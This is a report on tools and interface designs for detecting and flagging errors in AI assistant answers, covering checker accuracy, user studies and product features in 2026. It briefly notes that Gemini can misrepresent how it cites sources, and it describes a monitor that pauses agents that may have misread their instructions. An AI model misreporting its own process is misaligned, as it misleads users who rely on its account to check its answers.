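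Decision models are cheap enough to run on every answer. For the context errors, gpt-6-sol took about two seconds and 0.4 cents per verdict. The best decision model, Perplexity Decider, took a third of a second and cost less than a hundredth as much.

The checkers received the source text for context errors but no outside evidence for factual ones, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. This limits small checkers in particular. HAD, the detector by Xu and colleagues, correctly separated faulty answers from sound ones 89.1 percent of the time, but it often missed wrong facts and wrong connections between facts. Its F1 scores for those two types, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, were 36 and 27 out of 100. Xu and colleagues attributed this to gaps in the detector's background knowledge.

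Search can fill some of these gaps. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* that giving web search results to five Qwen3 models improved their detection of factual errors, usually by more than letting them reason first did. The weaker models gained most, though some still did worse than leading models that had no search results.

But retrieval does not always work. Cherif tested six methods on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than today's assistants. The best method, which asked the model to rate its own claims, scored a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one in 69 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method that retrieved outside evidence did so in only 45 percent, because it gave nearly every answer the same score. Cherif distinguishes factual, faithfulness and instruction errors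 but reports the results by subject, so the results don't show which types each method missed.

A flag also has to mark the right words. Qiu and colleagues asked 14 models whether passages contained factual errors and, if so, which words were wrong. On the English passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85 percent at detecting errors and had an F1 score of 73 for locating them. GPT-5.4 scored 71 percent and 43. If a flag marks the wrong words, a user may check them, find them correct and miss the error a line below.

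Qiu and colleagues also showed the models 500 English descriptions of people and things that do not exist, and let them answer "uncertain" instead of giving a verdict. None of the three accepted any description as genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93 percent of them and GPT-5.4 for 92 percent, and both judged the rest to be hallucinations. The smaller GPT-5 Mini judged 93 percent to be hallucinations. The test included no real people or things, so it does not show how often the models would doubt real but obscure ones.

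### Misses and false alarms

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. On context errors, Perplexity Decider and gpt-6-sol both scored 82.7 percent. But Perplexity Decider missed 31.5 percent of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent of the sound ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9 percent and wrongly flagged 28.8 percent.

The difference matters most when errors are rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 answers contain a context error, the rate used earlier to compare passages with explanations. If the checkers behaved as they did in the test, they would produce these results:

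| Checker | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Sound answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 27 | 13 | 31 | 47% |
| jev | 32 | 8 | 138 | 19% |
| gpt-6-sol | 38 | 2 | 276 | 12% |

With gpt-6-sol, users would see about seven false alarms for every real error and would probably learn to ignore the flags. With Perplexity Decider, about half the flags would be right, but a third of the errors would go unflagged. The false alarms might be acceptable in a hospital but probably not in a general chat assistant.

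A developer can shift this balance by changing how suspicious a claim must look before the interface flags it, but the best setting for one use may fail in another. Cherif chose thresholds on science questions, where 93 percent of the small models' answers were wrong, and applied them to common-sense questions, where 2.5 percent were wrong. The average F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.85 on the science questions and 0.06 on the common-sense questions.

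### Naming the kind of error

Detectors are much better at flagging errors than at classifying them. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) evaluates a detector on 4,086 financial question-answering examples. The detector correctly decided whether an answer contained a hallucination 95.6 percent of the time, but named the right subtype for only 56.1 percent of the hallucinations. It applied the label "unsupported inference" 1,072 times, 336 of them correctly. It also performed poorly on reasoning errors and on answers that drifted from the instructions.

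The wrong label can lead a user to dismiss a correct flag. In the example of the Olympics on Mars, if an interface labelled the answer "Paris" a factual error, the user might open an encyclopedia, see that the Games were in Paris and conclude that the checker was mistaken.

Simpler labels avoid some of this trouble. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on hallucination detection, distinguishes labels that give only the presence or degree of hallucination, labels that describe how a claim relates to the evidence, and detailed labels made for particular tasks. Labels about the evidence suggest what readers can do next. They can compare the two statements if the label is "the document contradicts this," or look elsewhere or leave the claim out if it is "the document doesn't mention this."

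### One colour, two colours and explanations

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested whether labels of this kind help. They wrote fictional company documents with GPT-5, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge, and had the model answer questions about them. They then planted errors in 63 of the 100 answers, some contradicting the documents and others adding claims the documents did not support. In this report's terms, all were context errors.

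Twelve people each worked through 20 answers with each of four displays, for a total of 960 trials. The displays were plain text, one colour for every suspicious sentence, separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences, and separate colours with a short explanation of each mark. In each trial, participants read an answer and had up to five minutes to complete three multiple-choice questions about what the documents said, and they could open the documents with a button. They were warned in the instructions that a marked sentence was not necessarily wrong.

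| Display | Quiz accuracy | Gain over the previous display |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% | |
| One colour | 84.4% | 6.3 points (p = 0.002) |
| A colour for each kind | 87.5% | 3.1 points (p = 0.17) |
| A colour for each kind, with explanations | 86.9% | −0.6 points (p = 0.84) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two displays were equally good. All three marked displays did clearly better than plain text, and two thirds of the largest gain came from showing people where to look. The gain from adding a second colour was not statistically clear. It could be real, since the experiment was small, but people took about 11 percent longer to finish a trial with two colours than with one.

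Participants ranked displays that gave more information as more useful, and ranked explanations highest. But explanations did not improve their scores and may have discouraged them from checking the documents. People opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers when they saw two colours and 9 times when they also saw explanations. The evidence for this difference was weak, and opening a document does not mean someone read it. Some participants wrote that the explanations let them answer immediately or served as extracts from the source.

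After the main experiment, the same participants worked through another 20 answers marked in two colours. Kamei and colleagues had deliberately flipped the labels in ten of them. Quiz accuracy was 78.6 percent on those ten and 90.0 percent on the rest (p = 0.04), which suggests that wrong marks mislead people even when they know marks can be wrong. But the two sets contained different questions, which may not have been equally hard, and everyone did this part last, when they were more practised and more tired.

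The detector in the main experiment, GPT-5, was unusually good. According to the labels assigned when the test was built, it flagged all 104 faulty sentences, gave 102 of them the right colour, and also flagged 19 of the 501 sound sentences. GPT-5 had also written the material, which may have made the errors easier for it to recognise. Because it missed no planted errors, the main experiment could not show what happens when a checker misses one.

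Participants could also get a quiz question right by finding the figure in the documents without noticing that the model's answer had it wrong, so the scores do not directly measure error detection or give a rate of overreliance. With only 12 participants, the preferences in particular may not hold for other people. Because both colours marked context errors, the experiment does not show whether distinguishing those from factual, logical or instruction errors would help.

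### What people prefer to see

Larger studies have measured how people feel about flags. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 208 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer with many errors and a source text they were to treat as accurate. They then rated six ways of marking the answer. These coloured everything on a scale from false to true, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numerical scores, and applied to either whole phrases or single terms.

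Participants most liked the display that coloured every phrase. In the first experiment, it raised trust from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7, even though about half of the answer was still wrong. Participants seem to have credited the system for exposing its errors. Trust fell among the few who had initially rated the answer as accurate, which suggests the colours showed them errors they had missed.

In the first experiment, the same display also raised ratings of how easy the answer seemed to check from 4.3 to 4.7. In the second experiment, the rise from 4.8 to 5.0 was not significant, and numbers on single terms made checking seem harder. Everyone saw the plain version first, so their later ratings may also reflect familiarity with the text.

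Do and colleagues did not count the errors that people found. They assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment and calculated them in the second by comparing the altered answer with a correct version. A real checker has no correct version for comparison and will sometimes colour a false phrase green. Marking every phrase may then do more harm than marking only the doubtful ones, because green looks like approval.

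### Do unflagged errors pass more easily?

Even without green marks, people may take the absence of a flag as approval. Villavicencio and colleagues suggested this as a reason that shading uncertain words made people agree with a model more often. The concern is stronger for a separate checker, because users have reason to think it has examined the whole answer.

Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) found signs of this effect in a survey of 17 people about HILL, an interface that sends ChatGPT's answer back to ChatGPT with instructions to act as an independent fact-checker, then highlights the errors it reports. HILL scored much higher than the ordinary interface for drawing attention to possible hallucinations (6.7 compared with 3.7 out of 7). But respondents were also less critical of statements that HILL presented as facts (3.8 compared with 5.1). Leiser and colleagues warn that this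 could increase overreliance when HILL misses an error.

On 128 test questions, HILL flagged something in 24 of the 38 wrong answers and in 28 of the 90 right ones, sometimes because it objected to a subjective statement. Of the 76 unflagged answers, 14 (18 percent) were wrong, compared with 30 percent of all answers, so people had some reason to be less critical of unflagged answers, but not to stop checking them. HILL used GPT-3.5, and current checkers do better. The survey recorded opinions, so it does not show whether people accepted more of the errors that HILL missed.

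Whether flags do more good than harm depends on the share of errors they cover, because overreliance is a weighted average of the rates at which people accept flagged and unflagged errors. Suppose, for illustration, that people accept 50 percent of wrong answers when there are no flags, but with flags they accept 20 percent of the flagged wrong answers and 80 percent of the unflagged ones. The flags would then reduce overreliance only if they covered more than half of the errors.

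A checker can be above that line for one type of error and below it for another. In tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues, jev flagged 79 percent of answers with context errors but only 19 percent of the contradictions in a set of step-by-step reasoning. With the invented acceptance rates, its flags would reduce overreliance from 50 to 32 percent on context errors but raise it to 69 percent on the contradictions. An interface could limit this overreliance by stating what the checker covers, for example "compared with your document; reasoning not checked". Such a statement might be more useful than a label on each error, though it only helps people who read it.

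To settle the dispute, researchers would need to leave some errors unflagged on purpose and compare how often people accept them with and without flags elsewhere in the answer. The experiments described here did not do this.

### Hiding or blurring doubtful content

If the checker is reliable, the interface could remove suspected errors instead of marking them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 IBM employees, who read ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. Each biography contained 34 factual claims on average, 43 percent of them false. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

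Each participant saw one of five versions of the text. One was unchanged, one highlighted the false claims, one highlighted the true claims, one replaced the false claims with "[..]", and one made them vaguer. In Do and Geyer's example of the vaguer version, a man's move to Paris in 1950 became a move to "another country in the 1950s".

| Version | Correct judgments | Opened Wikipedia | Trust (out of 5) |
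|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False claims highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True claims highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False claims removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False claims blurred | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People judged significantly more statements correctly when the interface removed or blurred false claims than when it highlighted them. None of the versions differed significantly from the unchanged text on this measure, so the low score for highlighting may be partly chance. It is still surprising, because the highlights came from human fact-checkers, and anyone who treated every highlighted claim as false should have judged almost every statement correctly. Participants apparently did not trust the highlights that much, and fewer of them opened Wikipedia, although that difference was not significant either.

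Removing and blurring scored higher because people never saw the false claims, not because they became better at detecting errors. That may be all a user wants, but it leaves the user dependent on the checker. Do and Geyer used human labels to identify false claims and corrected the blurred sentences by hand, but an automatic checker will also remove some true claims, and the reader won't be able to see what they were. If deletions followed gpt-6-sol's verdicts in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 276 sound answers would lose some of their content.

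Participants rated the shortened biographies as about equally complete, but they knew almost nothing about the people described, so they could not tell what was missing. Do and Geyer suggest revealing the hidden text when the user hovers over the gap. Blurring also works less well when the user needs the exact detail. For example, a model that is uncertain whether a dose is 100 or 500 mg should not tell a patient to take "a moderate amount".

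### Prompts that give no verdict

Another way to avoid false reassurance is to ask the user to check everything. Thinking-box, a design from the South Korean university KAIST, shows a short prompt beside each sentence to suggest what to verify, based on common patterns of hallucination. It does not label sentences right or wrong, and none looks approved because they all have prompts.

According to KAIST's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026), the 16 people who tried the design became significantly better at filtering out distorted claims, but they needed more time and mental effort than with a language model's verdicts. The summary gives no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how large the benefit was or whether people also rejected more true claims. KAIST also says the design builds lasting habits of checking, but showing that would require following people for weeks or months.

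In interviews for an earlier study, *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), participants described a similar effect. All 20 had seen prompts about their own thinking while using an AI search tool, and some said the prompts made them wonder where an answer had come from or ask for the opposing view. These self-reports don't measure how many errors they caught.

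Prompts of this kind do not depend on a checker's accuracy and can in principle cover every type of error. However, users must do all the checking themselves, including on the many sentences that are correct. In a long report, they may soon start skipping the prompts, just as Bo and colleagues expected people to ignore a fixed reminder to verify.

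## How do these features work together, and what do current products offer?

An answer can contain several kinds of error at once, so a user may need several features to find them all. Sometimes one feature shows only that something is wrong, and the user needs another to find out what. By late 2026, the major assistants offered links, source passages, editable plans and summaries of reasoning, but opening all of these for every answer would take much longer than reading the answer itself. People disagree about whether users should have to do this checking.

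### One answer with four errors

Suppose a user uploads a museum report that lists 40,000 visitors in 2023 and 50,000 in 2024. The user asks for exactly three bullet points covering the growth in visitors and the year the architect Frank Lloyd Wright died, which the report doesn't mention. The assistant returns four bullet points. In one, it writes that visitors rose "from 40,000 to 55,000, a rise of 25 percent", and in another it gives the year of Wright's death as 1969 instead of 1959.

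The extra bullet point is an instruction error, 55,000 is a context error and 1969 is a factual error. There is also a logical error, because 25 percent doesn't follow from the two visitor figures beside it:

(55,000 − 40,000) ÷ 40,000 = 37.5 percent.

The recalculation shows that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but not which one. A user could remove the conflict by changing 25 percent to 37.5 percent, 55,000 to 50,000, or 40,000 to 44,000. Only the passage in the report shows that 55,000 is wrong and 25 percent is right. A user who relied on the arithmetic alone and changed the percentage would replace a true figure with a false one, and the sentence would then pass any later consistency check.

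| Feature | Four bullet points | 55,000 visitors | 25 percent | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request display | Exposed if the user counts | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Recalculation | Hidden | Conflict with 25 percent | Conflict with 55,000 | Hidden |
| Passage display | Hidden | Exposed | Shown to be right | Hidden |
| Link to a biography | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed if the user reads it |

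A detailed reasoning trace might expose the wrong visitor figure. If the model wrote (50,000 − 40,000) ÷ 40,000 = 25 percent, the user can see that it read the report correctly but miscopied a number into the answer. A summary such as "calculated the growth in visitors" would hide this. An automatic checker that compares the answer with the report would flag 55,000. It would also mark 1969 as missing from the report, but it would do the same for 1959.

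The conflict between the numbers gives the user a reason to open the report. If the model had calculated the percentage from its own wrong figure, the answer would read "from 40,000 to 55,000, a rise of 37.5 percent", and a user who recalculated it would find nothing wrong. A spreadsheet would produce the same result if someone typed 55,000 into it, so software that prevents logical errors can remove a clue to a context error.

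### What products showed in late 2026

The companies' help pages, release notes and developer guides describe a feature for each type of error. Entries marked "undated" come from pages without a publication date. The table does not list everything each product can do.

| Type of error | Feature | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Links | ChatGPT: citations and a Sources button (undated; button harder to find for some users in August 2026). Gemini: Sources button (April 2025). Claude: citations in Research reports (undated). Perplexity: numbered citations (undated) |
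| Context | Passage view | NotebookLM: quotation on hover, with a jump to the source (undated). ChatGPT: files from connected storage beside the chat, with citations (September 2026) |
| Instruction | Plan or request view | ChatGPT: plan at the start of an answer (March 2026), list of remembered information used (May 2026), editable research plan (undated) |
| Logical | Reasoning view | ChatGPT and Claude: summaries of the reasoning (undated) |
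| Factual | Automatic check | Gemini: double-check button (October 2024; apparently withdrawn by October 2026) |
| Instruction | Automatic check | ChatGPT: pause when an agent may have misread its instructions (September 2026) |

**Links.** In ChatGPT, a user can click a citation to open the page or, on a desktop computer, point to it for a preview, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. When available, a Sources button lists the cited pages and other relevant links. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had sometimes moved this button into a three-dot menu, which adds a click. It was unclear whether this was a test or a change for everyone.

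Android Authority's *Gemini could clean up how it shares sources, similar to ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Gemini had already replaced the row of sources below its answers with a button. Links in Gemini's source panel may lead to websites, uploaded files or the user's own emails. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes them as sources and related content, so a biography of Wright listed there may not be where the model got its date. Perplexity puts numbered citations in the text by default, according to the marketing agency WebFX.

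**Passages.** NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about uploaded documents, comes closest to what a user needs to check the museum answer. Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM* explains that hovering over a citation shows the full quoted text, and selecting it opens the document at that place. By hovering, the user could see "50,000" without leaving the answer. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, NotebookLM cites a very short document as a whole, but the user then has little to read. The AI assistant described in Adobe's *Review citations and source content* opens the source file with the relevant part highlighted, and Adobe advises users to read the surrounding text too.

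ChatGPT's deep research mode proposes a plan that the user can edit before the work begins. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can also interrupt the research to change its focus or sources. The finished report comes with a list of sources and a history of the steps taken.

In March, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that GPT-5.4 Thinking could start ordinary answers by showing a plan, so that users could redirect it while it worked. OpenAI's later guide, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, doesn't mention this feature, so GPT-6 may not have it.

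ChatGPT can also show which saved memories, past chats and standing instructions shaped an answer. The museum's fourth bullet point, for example, might have come from an earlier instruction to end every summary with a recommendation. If so, the user could delete that instruction. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor.

Anthropic and OpenAI show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. In an earlier version of its guide to extended thinking, in which Claude reasons longer before answering, Anthropic recommended opening the thinking section because it can help with "learning and verification". But in its developer documentation, the company describes the visible text as a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and says developers can leave it out. A user checking the museum's growth rate would therefore depend on the summary including the calculation.

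Companies have reasons to withhold a model's full reasoning from users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for developers using its open models, advises against showing it because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions. In ChatGPT, a separate model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content from the summary. OpenAI adopted this arrangement for safety and confidentiality, and the summary may omit steps that users need to check an answer.

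Gemini used to have a button that searched Google for each factual statement in an answer. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, presented the button as a good way to show users how well a system works. According to an October 2024 version of Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, green highlighting meant the search had found similar content, and orange meant it had found either different content or nothing relevant. Unhighlighted statements were ones the system couldn't evaluate or didn't classify as factual.

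The colours would have been of limited use for the museum answer. The wrong year would probably have turned orange, since biographies of Wright are easy to find. If the museum's report was not online, both 55,000 and the correct 40,000 might have turned orange, because contradicted claims and claims with no evidence got the same colour. The button didn't compare the answer with the request, so it would not have flagged the fourth bullet point.

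By October 2026, Google's help page covered only the Sources button and related links, which suggests that Google had withdrawn the check. However, one regional help index still listed the old title, and the date of the change is unclear.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added a newer check to ChatGPT with a different purpose. The check monitors for cases in which an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, may have misinterpreted its instructions. ChatGPT may then pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide how to proceed. OpenAI describes this as a safety measure for agents, and it seems unlikely to stop an answer over a minor formatting error.

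None of the features in the table counts bullet points or recalculates a percentage in an ordinary answer, although conventional software can easily do both. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (Frank and Lund, 2025) argued that chat interfaces had developed more slowly than the models behind them. Most additions, such as file workspaces and choices of writing style, extended what the model could do. The paper also suggested that interfaces could prevent some hallucinations by letting users hide irrelevant parts of a long conversation from the model, but it did not test this.

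### What it costs to show everything

Judging by the experiments on each feature, opening a link adds about a minute, comparing a claim with a short passage takes about half a minute, and following a short worked solution takes about a minute. A user who did all three for the museum answer would spend about two and a half minutes checking four bullet points. Doing this for 20 answers a day would take about 50 minutes. These are rough estimates because the experiments used different tasks.

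Whether a check is worth making depends on what it could save. Let p be the chance that the answer contains an error of the kind in question, g the amount by which the check raises the user's chance of catching it, L the time lost if the error goes unnoticed, and t the time the check takes. The check saves time on average if

p × g × L > t.

Suppose 5 percent of answers contain such an error, and a half-minute check raises the chance of catching it by 40 percentage points. The check saves time on average if a missed error would waste more than 25 minutes. A wrong figure in a funding application could easily waste that long, but a wrong answer to a trivia question rarely would. The formula leaves out right answers that the user wrongly rejects, which make checking less worthwhile. It also includes only lost time, so it doesn't suit medical or legal errors.

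Adding a second feature can reduce the benefit of the first. In the Theta experiment, people accepted more wrong answers when they had links and an explanation than when they had only links. People who saw confidence scores in a diagram opened fewer sources than people who saw no scores. Users have limited attention and may give most of it to the feature that takes the least effort, even if it is the least informative.

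Asking users to approve each step has a similar problem. Since June 2026, users have been able to set ChatGPT to ask every time before using a connected app, only before making changes, or only before important changes. In September, OpenAI made the default for new health connections more permissive. It reported that more than 70 percent of people using the health feature already let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. This suggests that most people will switch off a repeated prompt if they can, although these prompts concern permission to use data rather than the detection of errors.

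Designers often put the details behind a button. This keeps the answer readable, but few people press such buttons, so what stays in view matters a lot. Which details are best to show depends on the task.

For quick questions where a mistake would do little harm, a single link beside the main claim, with a preview, is probably enough. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has replied faster to some common questions when it has a "high-confidence answer ready". Confidence then helps decide how the system responds, and the user has no score to interpret. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while still thinking or searching, then add further findings. Someone who reads only the first lines could miss a finding that changes the answer, so the interface should make clear when the answer is complete.

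**Document work.** Users need to see the supporting passage near each figure or factual claim, and to be able to open the full document quickly. When an assistant revises a text, showing the changes saves the user from rereading everything. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, shows code changes this way and lets users edit or discard them. In a revised document, the user would see that 50,000 had become 55,000, but would still need to check the source report to know which was right.

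**Calculation.** Ordinary software should do the arithmetic and show the formula with its inputs. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been available worldwide inside Excel and Google Sheets, where users can inspect the formulas in the cells. OpenAI tells users to review the output before relying on it. In the museum example, the user would have to check that the growth formula divides by the 2023 figure and that both inputs match the report. Mistakenly dividing by the later year's figure would give 20 percent, even with the correct inputs.

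During a long agent task, the user needs different features at different stages. Before the agent starts, an editable plan is the most useful feature, because the user can still easily correct a misreading of the task.

Users can't watch every step while an agent works. ChatGPT Work, an agent that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, lets users follow its progress and change its direction, and asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as payments. OpenAI's "dots", released in September, continue working between conversations and bring back results for review. GPT-6 Pro can split a task among several agents, and users can open each completed part to see what the agent did. If five agents took 20 steps each, reading the record at ten seconds a step would take about 17 minutes. A short list of the decisions that affected the result would be easier to check, but it could omit an important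 one.

### Should users have to check at all?

Companies that make assistants generally ask users to verify important answers. OpenAI tells people who search with ChatGPT to open a cited source, check that it supports the answer, check its publication date, and use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. It also asks users of its PowerPoint tool to review important claims and numbers before sharing their slides. Asking the assistant where its answer came from is not a substitute for these checks. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* acknowledges that Gemini can misrepresent how it carries out functions such as citing sources.

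One argument for leaving this work to users is that they know things the company doesn't. The museum's user knows whether three bullet points is a strict limit, whether the uploaded report is the final version and what will happen if the figures are wrong. Users are also often held responsible for the result, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, where the court sanctioned two lawyers and their firm over the invented cases. If people leave all checking to software, they have no protection when it misses an error or removes something true.

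The argument against leaving checks to users is based mainly on how people behave. Most don't open sources, and those who do still accept many wrong answers. A warning to check may therefore protect the company more than the reader. Having a million people look up the same date is also inefficient when the developer could correct the answer once. Some checks need no judgement, such as counting bullet points, testing whether a link opens or recalculating a percentage. Leaving these to users makes them less reliable and takes more work overall.

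Companies may also lack an incentive to make checking easy. In *Catch Me if You Search*, when people saw search results, they caught more errors but rated the model lower. If ChatGPT's Sources button moves into a menu, fewer people will presumably find the pages that OpenAI tells them to check. Glenn Gabe, who noticed the change, wondered whether it was meant to draw more attention to advertisements. There is no evidence of that, and a wish for a tidier screen would explain the change equally well.

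Developers can also reduce the number of errors that reach users. In August 2026, OpenAI reported an internal evaluation on financial, medical and legal questions. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62 percent less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 68 percent less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, than with GPT-5.5 Instant. These reductions are relative, so a 68 percent drop could take the error rate from 20 to 6.4 percent or from 2 to 0.64 percent, and users should behave very differently in the two cases.

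Users also have less reason to check each answer as models improve. In the earlier calculation, a half-minute check was worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than 25 minutes. If errors became 68 percent less common, that threshold would rise to about 78 minutes. Users would be right to check less often, but they would also get less practice at noticing errors, and the remaining errors might be harder to find.

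The work is best divided between software and the user according to the kind of check. Software should handle checks that have a definite rule, and show the evidence when it finds a conflict it can't resolve. In the museum answer, it could remove the extra bullet point without asking the user, if the required content fitted into three. It could also find the year of Wright's death in several independent sources. For the visitor numbers, it could show the report's sentence beside the claim and flag that 55,000 doesn't match. The user would still have to notice if the museum's 50,000 covered only paid admissions when the funding application required a count of all visitors.
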